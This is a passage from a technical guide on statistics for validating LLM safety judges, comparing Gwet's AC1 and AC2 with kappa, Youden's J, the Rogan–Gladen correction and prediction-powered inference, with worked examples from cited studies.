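| 20% | 0.79 | 0.905 | 0.756 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.955 | 0.947 |
| 2% | 0.46 | 0.963 | 0.980 |
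| 1% | 0.31 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.967 | 0.999 |

The two cross at a prevalence of about 4%. At 1%, the working judge makes about 33 mistakes in 1,000 answers, nearly all of them false alarms, while the judge that passes everything makes only 10. That judge's kappa is 0 in every row.

The same reversal occurs in real data. On the Llama answers that Wan and colleagues labelled, OpenAI's moderation classifier has an AC1 of 0.915, while a judge that passed every answer would have 0.952.

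AC1 also slightly favours judges that flag too few answers. A judge that misses 30 harmful answers and wrongly flags 10 agrees with people as often as the judge in the running example, but it flags fewer answers. This lowers r and raises its AC1 to 0.957, even though its kappa is much lower.

### An AC1 of zero does not mean random labelling

If the judge flagged a random 7% of the answers, its observed agreement with people would average 88.7%. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.873.

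AC1 couldn't fall much further even if the judge missed every harmful answer. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (Honda and Ohyama, 2020) gives the range of values that AC1 can take at each average flag rate. At a rate of 6%, the minimum is 0.865, which a judge would get by flagging 70 answers and missing all 50 harmful ones. AC1 therefore runs only from 0.865 for the worst possible judge to 1 for a perfect one, so 0.955 is less impressive than it looks.

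Kappa measures the same agreement as AC1 but sets zero at the random flagger's score. The judge's AC1 exceeds the random flagger's by 0.082, and a perfect judge's AC1 would exceed it by 0.127 at the same flag rates. Kappa is the ratio of these two differences, 0.65. A reader who knows both raters' flag rates can therefore convert one coefficient into the other, so reporting a second coefficient alongside those rates adds no information.

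Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, show the same effect in simulations. Their simulated annotators ignored the items and assigned each label at random with 20% probability. AC1 averaged 0.53, while a coefficient of the same type as Fleiss' kappa stayed within 0.01 of zero. Menzner and Leidner don't regard the 0.53 as an error, because the two coefficients have different baselines. But they recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, because an evaluator who chooses afterwards can pick the most flattering one.

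Their worked example shows that unused categories can also raise AC1. Three annotators looked for 31 kinds of media bias in four sentences and never used 20 of them. AC1 was 0.90 over all 31 kinds and 0.65 over the 11 that someone used. The Fleiss-type coefficient was 0.23 in both cases. A safety rubric with dozens of harm categories could raise AC1 by including many that never occur in the sample.

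Vach and Gerke explain that the term 2r(1 − r) in AC1 is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool differ, so it is an expected rate of disagreement, whereas kappa uses an expected rate of agreement. For a fixed observed agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more lopsided, and kappa falls. When the two raters' labels are unrelated, kappa is 0, but AC1 can be positive or negative. Vach and Gerke conclude that terms written for ranges of kappa, such as "substantial", don't apply to AC1.

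Their argument still leaves AC1 usable as a measure of how often two raters give the same label to an answer from this population, with a small discount for guessing. That measure is sensible for two human labellers who are supposed to be interchangeable, if mistakes in either direction are equally serious. AC1 is also less sensitive than kappa to a single label. In the earlier example of two raters who agree that one subject in 100 is positive, one extra positive label lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66 but AC1 only to 0.99. But when harm is rare, observed agreement serves the same purpose almost as well without a theory of guessing. In the running example, AC1 and observed agreement differ by half a percentage point.

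### AC2 for graded scales

AC1 counts only exact matches as agreement, so on a harm scale from 1 to 5 it treats ratings of 4 and 5 as complete disagreement. AC2 gives partial credit for close ratings. The guide *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC2 as the weighted version of AC1 for ordinal and interval scales.

The evaluator chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for every pair of scores. With linear weights on a five-point scale, scores one point apart get a credit of 0.75, and with quadratic weights they get 0.94. Observed agreement becomes the average credit over all answers. The chance term is the average weight between two different scores, plus a small share for identical ones, multiplied by the variation in the labels:

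chance agreement = (sum of all weights) × (sum of π(1 − π)) / [q(q − 1)],

where q is the number of points on the scale and the first sum runs over every ordered pair of scores, including identical ones.

AC2 has the same problem as AC1 when harm is rare. Suppose people rate 1,000 answers, giving 900 of them a score of 1 and 25 each a score of 2, 3, 4 and 5. A judge that gives every answer a 1 gets an average credit of 0.953 with quadratic weights. The chance term is 0.091, so AC2 is 0.95, even though the judge does not distinguish between any of the answers.

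### Stability in simulations and clinical ratings

The main argument for AC1 is its stability. Gwet simulated two raters who labelled 20 to 100 subjects, of whom 95% had a trait. Each rater guessed with a set probability and was otherwise right. When both guessed on 5% of subjects, AC1 was on average less than 1% below the true reliability, while kappa was 32% to 39% below. When one rater guessed on 20% and the other on 5%, AC1 was 1% to 2% too low and kappa was 56% to 60% too low. Kappa also varied much more between samples. With 20 subjects and both raters guessing on 5%, its standard deviation was about 0.39, compared with 0.06 for AC1.

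These results show that AC1 works well when raters behave as its derivation assumes. They can't show that raters do behave this way, because the simulation used the same coin-toss model to generate the labels and to define the true reliability. Menzner and Leidner cite a simulation study by Konstantinidis and two co-authors, which also found that AC1 often varied less than several versions of kappa. Low variance is desirable if a coefficient responds to what is being measured, but one that can only range from 0.865 to 1 will vary little whether or not the judge recognises harm.

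This stability can hide complete disagreement about which cases belong to a rare category, as one of Gwet's examples shows. Two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. One labels 2 people negative and the other labels 5 negative, with no overlap. Observed agreement is 94.4% and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the raters highly reliable and treats their Scott's pi of −0.03 as a paradox. But if "negative" were the harmful label, the raters would not have agreed on a single harmful case.

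The best-known clinical comparison has the same weakness. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) studied diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients at a hospital in Thailand. Nine raters worked in eight pairs, and the analysis covered the four pairs that had seen the most patients, 53 in total. Both raters in a pair decided whether each patient had each of 12 disorders, which gave 48 small tables of 8 to 19 patients each.

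Observed agreement ranged from 84% to 100%. AC1 ranged from 0.752 to 1.000, with a mean of 0.953, and kappa from 0 to 1.000, with a mean of 0.821. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, conclude that AC1 is superior because it stayed close to observed agreement and changed little with prevalence. They had no independent diagnosis to test either coefficient against, so they in effect judged the coefficients by their closeness to observed agreement. AC1 would meet that standard for almost any set of labels that fall mostly in one category.

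In four of the tables, kappa was 0 and AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. In each, one rater diagnosed one patient with the disorder and the other diagnosed nobody. These pairs showed no shared ability to recognise the disorder, but with only 8 or 10 patients they had little chance to. A reader could wrongly conclude from kappa that the raters were poor, or from AC1 that they were good. In ten other tables, neither rater diagnosed anyone. The paper gives kappa as 1.000 for these, but the formula leaves it undefined.

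### A comparison over a million tables

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (Silveira and Siqueira, 2022) calculates ten agreement coefficients, and adjusted forms of some of them, for all 1,028,789 two-by-two tables with totals from 1 to 68. It recommends Holley and Guilford's G index as the first choice and AC1 as a close second, and it rates kappa as a poor measure of agreement.

The study used the G index, which for two labels is the same as PABAK, as its standard for comparing AC1 and kappa. The median rank correlation with G was 0.993 for AC1 and 0.866 for kappa. It also compared significance tests on the 47,905 tables with a total of 64, and counted kappa as mistaken in the roughly 21% of them where its test gave a different result from G's. Since G depends only on observed agreement, the study shows that AC1 follows observed agreement very closely and that kappa doesn't,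 but it doesn't show which coefficient an evaluator should use.

One of Silveira and Siqueira's test tables has the same proportions as the judge that passes everything. One rater says "yes" to all 200 items, and the other says "yes" to 190 and "no" to 10. AC1 is 0.947 and kappa is 0. Silveira and Siqueira call AC1's value adequate and list kappa's zero among its failures, but the zero is more useful to a safety evaluator.

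They do have a principled reason for their choice. They want to measure agreement, which is whether matching labels outnumber conflicting ones, but kappa is sensitive to association, which is whether one rater's label helps predict the other's. The distinction is sound, but it is a reason not to use AC1 to validate a judge. A judge is useful only if its verdict provides information about whether an answer is harmful, and a judge that labels every answer "harmless" provides none.

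### Testing the coefficients against known answers

The strongest evidence for AC1 comes from an experiment reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgements were right. They assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgements. The sessions varied in the number of categories (two to eight), in how unevenly the items fell into them (50–50, 75–25 or 99–1) and in difficulty, which depended on how many pixels separated the two longest bars.

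To find the true reliability, the researchers first counted how often two raters agreed on a wrong answer. They had designed the bars so that people would guess only between the longest two, and two people who guess will agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one. They therefore doubled the wrong agreement to get the true chance agreement, and subtracted that from observed agreement. This definition of chance is narrower than Gwet's, which also counts cases where one rater knows the answer and the other guesses it.

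| | Variation in true reliability explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 84% | 0.130 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.093 |
| S | 69% | 0.096 |
| Cohen's kappa | 31% | 0.324 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 31% | 0.323 |

AC1 came closest to the true values on average, while observed agreement best predicted which sessions were more reliable. In the most uneven sessions, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04. The results for yes-or-no labels were less favourable to AC1, but it was still closer than kappa, with true reliability averaging 0.54, AC1 0.47 and kappa 0.23. When the two labels were equally common, AC1 and kappa both averaged 0.37 and were equally far from the true values.

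Zhao and colleagues' experiment also found that people guess mainly on hard items, as Gwet assumed in designing AC1. True chance agreement rose from 2% on the easiest comparisons to 38% on the hardest. But AC1's chance term rose only from 15% to 19%, because it depends on how lopsided the labels are, which was unrelated to difficulty in this experiment. Zhao and colleagues attribute AC1's accuracy partly to errors that cancel out.

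These findings don't carry over well to rare harms. The raters didn't know how common each answer was and couldn't have worked it out, so they had no reason to favour the common one. But people who label safety data soon notice that most answers are harmless, and a model judge can lean strongly towards either label. Rare and common answers were also about equally hard to get right in the experiment, whereas in a safety evaluation the rare ones may be much harder, because safety-trained models may produce harm mostly in subtle forms.

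A more basic problem is that true reliability, as the experiment defines it, can barely distinguish a working judge from one that passes everything. If the reference labels in the running example are all correct, the judge and the people never agree on a wrong label, so chance agreement is zero by the experiment's definition and true reliability equals observed agreement. It would be 0.96 for the working judge and 0.95 for the judge that passes everything. A 99–1 session has the same problem on a smaller scale. It contains about one rare item in 100, so a pair of raters who always got that item wrong would lose hardly any reliability.

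The experiment therefore supports using AC1 rather than kappa to estimate raters' accuracy across all items when samples differ in their mix of labels. It provides no evidence that AC1 shows whether raters recognise the rare label.

### AC1 and AC2 in studies of judge models

Some recent studies of judges prefer Gwet's coefficients because their labels are skewed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) at Bloomberg studied systems that retrieve legal documents and write answers from them. They compared how six model judges and people rated the relevance of the retrieved passages from 1 to 4, using 117 queries from users such as lawyers and librarians. They warn that Krippendorff's alpha can mislead when ratings are skewed, and recommend AC2 together with rank correlations.

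| Judge | Observed agreement | Alpha | AC2, linear weights | AC2, quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o came first on all seven measures in the study, so the choice of coefficient didn't affect which judge ranked first. The choice of weights had more effect than the switch from alpha to AC2. For most judges, alpha lies between the linear and quadratic versions of AC2, and Llama 2 70B is well behind the larger Prometheus model with linear weights but slightly ahead of it with quadratic ones. A coefficient's behaviour under skew would matter most for the hallucination ratings, which Pradhan and colleagues report are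 strongly skewed, but they don't report agreement with people for those ratings. The formula for AC2 in their appendix mistakenly uses alpha's denominator, so it shouldn't be used to calculate AC2.

*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026), an information retrieval paper, uses AC1 as its main measure of agreement between people and four judges. The data came from two years of a public search competition, with 9,260 and 11,386 judgements of whether a document was relevant to a query. People had marked 27% of the documents as relevant in one year and 15% in the other. The researchers grouped query–document pairs by meaning and calculated agreement within each group to find the kinds of query on which judges and people systematically differ.

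Mohtadi and Demartini chose AC1 because many groups contained almost only irrelevant documents. Kappa fell towards zero in these groups, while AC1 still varied from group to group. AC1 is reasonable for finding where labels often conflict. But in a group where almost all documents have the same label, AC1 is nearly the same as observed agreement, so it shows how often the labels conflict but very little about whether the judge can recognise a relevant document.

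AC1 also complicates comparisons between groups. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80% of the pairs in each of two groups. Its AC1 is 0.60 in the group where half the labels are "relevant" and 0.76 in the group where a tenth are. The researchers flag a query as prone to bias when its AC1 differs greatly between groups, and some of that difference may come from the mix of labels. Honda and Ohyama provide a test of whether AC1 is the same in several groups, but it can't separate bias from the effect of the label mix. Comparing plain disagreement rates would at least remove the part of the difference that AC1's chance term adds.

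## Measuring the judge's errors and correcting the harm rate

An evaluator who treats the human labels as correct can measure the judge's error rates separately on harmful and harmless answers, then use them to correct the raw harm rate. This works if the error rates are accurate and apply to the model being tested. When harm is rare, a small error in the estimate of the judge's specificity (the share of harmless answers it labels harmless) can be larger than the harm rate itself.

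### Five measures of a judge's errors

| Measure | Calculation | Judge in the running example | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | harmful answers flagged / all harmful answers | 40/50 = 0.80 | 0 |
| Specificity | harmless answers passed / all harmless answers | 920/950 = 0.968 | 1 |
| Precision | harmful answers flagged / all flagged answers | 40/70 = 0.57 | undefined |
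| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Machine-learning papers often call sensitivity "recall" and report one minus specificity as the false-positive rate.

Of the five measures, only precision depends on prevalence by definition, because its denominator includes both harmful and harmless answers. It is the right measure for someone who has to read the flagged answers, but it doesn't carry over to a model with a different harm rate. The other four (sensitivity, specificity, J and balanced accuracy) do, provided the new model's answers are equally easy for the judge to label correctly. If people labelled a sample chosen by verdict, these four need the weights described earlier. Precision doesn't need them, because it is calculated only from flagged answers, which all had the same chance of selection.

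### Why J suits comparisons between models

Evaluators often use a judge to compare models, and Collot and colleagues argue that J is the right measure of a judge for this purpose. If a model's harm rate is h, the judge flags harmful answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity and harmless ones at a rate of one minus its specificity, so

flag rate = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h) = (1 − specificity) + J × h.

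The term (1 − specificity) is the same for every model, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's flag rate from another's, leaving J times the true difference in harm rates. For models with harm rates of 5% and 1%, the judge in the running example flags 7.0% and 3.9% of answers, so a true gap of 4 percentage points appears as 3.1. A J of 0 would erase the gap, and a negative J would reverse it.

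Collot and colleagues want a measure that also ignores prevalence and doesn't change when "harmful" and "harmless" swap roles. F1 fails on both counts. They recommend reporting balanced accuracy, which ranks judges exactly as J does, because its scale from 0 to 1 is more familiar. Their main example compares two judges on 1,000 answers, 8.3% of them harmful:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
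| Harmful answers flagged | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

F1 and observed agreement favour judge B, while balanced accuracy favours judge A, which Collot and colleagues consider the correct choice.

They also simulated 100,000 evaluations. Each had five models, with harm rates drawn evenly from 1% to 50%, and three judges, with sensitivities and false-positive rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1. They used a metric to choose one judge based on a labelled sample, then checked whether that judge ordered the models best.

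| Metric used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of model pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| F1 averaged over both labels | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Observed agreement | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The main text gives 800 labelled answers and 200 test answers per model, and the appendix gives 2,000 of each. The choice of judges matters more, because half of all judges drawn this way are worse than guessing. The metrics therefore often compared a useful judge with a harmful one, whereas real candidates tend to be much closer in quality. The average harm rate was about 25%. Collot and colleagues repeated the simulation with harmful answers making up only 0.5% to 5% of the labelled sample, and balanced accuracy still had the smallest loss. However, they did not vary the models' harm rates.

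### Where J can pick the wrong judge

J measures how much of a true difference between models appears in the flag rates, but not how much random noise the flag rates contain. Because an evaluation has a limited number of answers, the flag rate varies from sample to sample, and false alarms increase that variation. If a judge flags a share q of the answers, its power to detect a small difference between models depends on J divided by the square root of q(1 − q). In the example with 8.3% prevalence, this ratio is 1.55 for judge A and 1.53 for judge B, so the two judges have almost the same power.

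In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, where 20% of answers are harmful, the judge with the higher J is the worse choice. The first judge flags 25% of harmful answers and 2.5% of harmless ones, for a J of 0.225. The second flags 20% of harmful answers and no harmless ones, for a J of 0.20. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better, but an evaluator who used it would need about a third more answers from each model to detect the same small difference between models.

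The problem grows as harm becomes rarer, because nearly all the noise then comes from false alarms. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 has a higher J than the judge in the running example, 0.85 against 0.77, and is slightly better at comparing models when half their answers are harmful. But when about 1% are harmful, it needs twice as many answers as the running example's judge to detect the same difference. The phi coefficient takes this noise into account, so it ranks judges in the right order if the validation sample has about the same prevalence as the models' answers.

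Evaluators may also care about the consequences of individual errors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven safety judges on Chinese answers to adversarially worded requests, about a fifth of which were harmful. One judge, Qwen3Guard, can label an answer disputed. If the evaluator counts disputed answers as safe, Qwen3Guard catches 45% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 7% of harmless ones. Counting them as unsafe raises these rates to 60% and 15%, and J from 0.39 to 0.45.

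On these data, each extra harmful answer caught brings about two extra false alarms. If only 1% of answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, it would bring about 54, but the change would still raise J by the same amount. Choosing by J means treating one miss as being as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms, where p is the prevalence. That is 4 false alarms at a prevalence of 20%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. A team that screens for catastrophic harm may accept this ratio or a higher one, but a team whose staff must read every flagged answer may not. It is better to state how many false alarms one miss counts as, then compare the options by their total errors with misses weighted by that number.

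J also depends on prevalence when the reference labels contain errors. In the earlier example, a labeller who wrongly marked 2% of harmless answers as harmful lowered the judge's measured sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.59 and its measured J from 0.77 to 0.56. In a sample where half the answers were harmful, the same labeller would lower J only to 0.75, because the false labels would make up a much smaller share of the answers labelled harmful.

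These figures assume that the judge and the labeller make unrelated mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, the judge will look more accurate than it is. This is a risk in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, where three language models supplied the initial labels. Experts checked only a fifth of the answers on which all three agreed. If a judge makes the same mistake as the three models on an unchecked answer, it will be marked correct.

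### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The equation for the flag rate can be solved for the harm rate:

harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it for LLM judges. The numerator subtracts the false alarm rate that a harmless model would produce, and dividing by J undoes the shrinkage.

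Suppose the judge in the running example flags 7% of one model's answers and 4% of another's. The corrected harm rates are

(0.07 − 0.0316) / 0.768 = 5.0% and (0.04 − 0.0316) / 0.768 = 1.1%.

The second model's raw harm rate is a little more than half the first's, but after correction it is only about a fifth. This judge's misses and false alarms cancel out at a harm rate of 13.6%, so it overstates rates below that and understates rates above it.

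At a flag rate of 4%, nearly four in five flags are false alarms, so the corrected rate depends heavily on the estimated specificity. The corrected rate is 1.1%, but it would be 0.4% if the specificity were half a percentage point lower and 1.7% if it were half a point higher. The validation sample of 950 harmless answers is too small to rule out either value, since the standard error of the specificity is 0.57 points.

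*SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark of power-seeking by AI models, applied the correction to even rarer behaviour. Its judge flagged 51 runs across 2,800 tasks, or about 1.8%. With an assumed sensitivity of 0.80, the corrected rate would be 2.3% if the specificity were 1, 1.0% if it were 0.99, and negative if it were below 0.982. Estimating a specificity of 0.99 to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 labelled harmless runs. *SysAdmin* describes the corrected estimate as unbiased, which is strictly true only when the error rates are known exactly.

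Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, estimated specificity on one film dataset from only three labels. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero.

Evaluators often replace a negative corrected rate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so for a judge that decides whether two review comments make similar points. The judge's sensitivity was 61/70 = 0.871 and its specificity was 91/94 = 0.968, so any flag rate below 3.2% becomes zero. But three false positives in 94 negative cases are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. A corrected rate of zero therefore shows only that false positives could explain all the flags.

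Low sensitivity causes a different problem, because the judge may flag almost nothing even if the harm rate is high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring a commercial transaction agent caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge caught a fifth of all harmful answers and flagged none in 1,000, the harm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The paper doesn't claim even this limit for its own judge, because it measured the share of failure patterns caught, and the correction requires the share of individual conversation turns caught.

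The variance of the corrected rate shows how much these uncertainties matter. If the judge labels n answers and the validation sample contains m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones, it is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − h)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + h² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

Dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 1.7 for the judge in the running example, by 11 for a judge with a J of 0.3, and by 100 for one with a J of 0.1.

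With the 1,000 labelled answers in the running example and another 20,000 that only the judge has labelled, the corrected harm rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.83 percentage points. An evaluator with these data would get a more precise estimate by using only the human labels, which gives a standard error of 0.69 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the general condition under which the correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.96 at a harm rate of 5%, and at least 0.99 at a harm rate of 1%. The paper tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction is therefore most attractive when an evaluator can reuse one validation sample for many models, so that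 each new model needs no human labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people have labelled a random sample of the tested model's own answers, prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses those labels better. It starts from the human estimate and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts differ between the labelled sample and the other answers:

harm rate = share that people labelled harmful + λ × (flag rate on the other answers − flag rate in the sample).

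Basic PPI sets λ to 1, while a refinement called PPI++ picks the λ that minimises the variance. In the running example, people labelled 5% of the sample as harmful and the judge flagged 7% of it. Suppose the judge flags 8% of the 20,000 other answers, which suggests the sample contains slightly too few harmful ones. Basic PPI raises the estimate by the full percentage point, to 6%. The variance-minimising λ here is 0.53, so PPI++ raises the estimate to only 5.5%.

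The best λ is close to 0.56, the difference between the share of flagged answers that are harmful (57%) and the share of passed answers that are harmful (1%). It is slightly lower because the number of other answers is finite. For a judge that guesses at random, λ would be about 0 and the estimate would depend on the human labels. A poor judge therefore does little damage to the estimate under PPI++, but makes it extremely unstable under Rogan–Gladen.

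Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that basic PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also show that for yes-or-no labels no standard estimator improves on a well-tuned PPI++. Applying their formulas to the running example, with a harm rate of 5%, gives these standard errors:

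| Estimate from 1,000 human labels and 20,000 further verdicts | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.83 |
| Human labels alone | 0.69 |
| Basic PPI | 0.65 |
| PPI++ | 0.53 |

PPI++ is as precise here as about 1,700 human labels would be, but the gain depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues tested two judges on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using 10% of the votes as human labels. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the 90% confidence intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, which covers almost every possible win rate, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++. Judges this weak added practically nothing, because the 41 to 49 human labels in each estimate would alone give an interval at most about 0.26 wide.

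*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library for these methods and tests them on the R-Judge safety benchmark, where the judge's raw rate was off by about 13 percentage points. The PPI-based methods removed this bias and modestly improved precision, with 90% intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone. Getting intervals that narrow without the judge would take roughly 40% to 55% more human labels.

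PPI needs labels from the tested model because the judge's average error depends on the harm rate. In the running example, the judge's flag rate for the first model is 2 percentage points too high. If an evaluator uses that model's labels for the less harmful model, which has a flag rate of 4%, basic PPI subtracts 2 points and gives a harm rate of 2%, when the true rate is 1.1%. The flag rate is 2.9 points too high because the less harmful model produces fewer misses to offset the false alarms. PPI++ is even less accurate, because it starts from the first model's harm rate of 5% and lowers it only to 3.4%.

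*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowing labels from another model gives the right answer only if λ equals 1/J. In the example, 5% + (4% − 7%) / 0.768 is 1.1%, the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Anyone who reuses labels across models therefore has to divide by J, whichever method they start from.

### Reusing error rates for another model

The Rogan–Gladen correction can use labeled outputs from another model only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models. This assumption can easily fail because a judge's verdicts also depend on features of the text other than harmfulness. For instance, OpenAI's moderation classifier had lower specificity on Llama-3 than on Llama-2 because it flagged Llama-3's refusals when they mentioned weapons. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that judges validated on one model's outputs become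 less accurate on others' because models write differently.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting error. In a large sample, the corrected rate is off by

[h × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − h) × (change in specificity)] / J,

where each change is the judge's value on the new model minus its value on the old one, and J comes from the old model. Suppose the new model's harm rate is 1%. If the judge's sensitivity on its answers is 10 percentage points lower, the corrected rate is only 0.13 points too low. If its specificity is 1 point lower, the corrected rate is 1.3 points too high, more than double the true value. Two models swap places in the ranking when the difference between their errors exceeds the true difference between them.

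Fiedler found such a reversal on real data. He compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. One judge, Mistral Large, marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

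| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels from both models | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled the mistake. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence but produced an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ favoured the right model but overstated its lead, and its interval missed the true value. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same pattern.

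Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the difference in J could be zero. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the two models were nearly tied (73.8% against 73.5%) and the difference in J under Mistral Large was not statistically significant. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind in mathematics, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6.

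For rare harms, the difference in J is also the wrong thing to check, because it can hide a change in specificity. If the judge's specificity is 1 percentage point lower on the new model and its sensitivity is 1 point higher, J is unchanged, but the estimate of a 1% harm rate is 1.3 points too high. Specificity should therefore be compared separately. This is easy because nearly every randomly chosen answer is harmless and can be used to measure it.

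Even successive versions of the same system can differ too much for a judge's error rates on one to apply to the other. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 20 pairs of versions of a coding agent on 250 software issues. Automated tests showed which fixes worked, and three language models judged the same fixes. Correcting the new version's success rate with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

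Li's formulas show why the correction can make the comparison less accurate. If D is the true difference between the versions and δ is the part of the difference in flag rates caused by changes in the judge's error rates, the raw comparison is off by δ − (1 − J) × D and the corrected one by δ/J. With a J of 0.4, a true improvement of 2 points and a δ of 3 points, the raw comparison overstates the improvement by 1.8 points and the corrected one by 7.5. When two versions are close, the raw comparison loses little of the true difference, so dividing by J mostly enlarges the error from δ.

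The judges also accepted more failed fixes from more capable agents, and the same pattern appeared in a later check on a different family of coding agents. A plausible explanation is that a better agent's failures look more like successes. If safety training makes a model's remaining harmful answers look more like harmless ones, a judge's sensitivity measured on an older model will overstate its sensitivity on the newer one. Li's data concern coding, so they don't show that safety training has this effect.

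One possible remedy is to estimate separate error rates for different types of answer, such as short and long ones, and weight them by how often each model gives each type. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which the sensitivity of three judges fell from 0.84–0.88 on the shortest task records to 0.18–0.48 on the longest. But estimating separate rates requires many labels. In a simulation with 48 types of record and 600 labels, the types with at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures made up only 21% of the new agent's records, and with 4,800 labels they still made up only 80%.

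No formula can correct the harm rate for types of answers that have too few labels. If these types make up 20% of a model's answers, its overall harm rate could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide, unless the evaluator assumes something about them.

Labelling a small random sample of each tested model's answers works much better. Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose records differed in type. Correcting with a single set of error rates gave estimates that were off by up to 24.5 points, even when those rates were known exactly, and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Adding random human audits reduced the largest bias to below 0.3 points, using a generalised form of PPI that allows some answers a higher chance of selection than others. In the simulation with 48 types, auditing a random 12% of records kept the average error at about 2 points, regardless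 of how many older labels were available.

The judge may contribute little once these labels exist. In Li's comparisons of two versions on the same tasks, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%. Methods that estimate error rates without reference labels need assumptions about how judges' errors are related.

### Testing whether harm is below a limit

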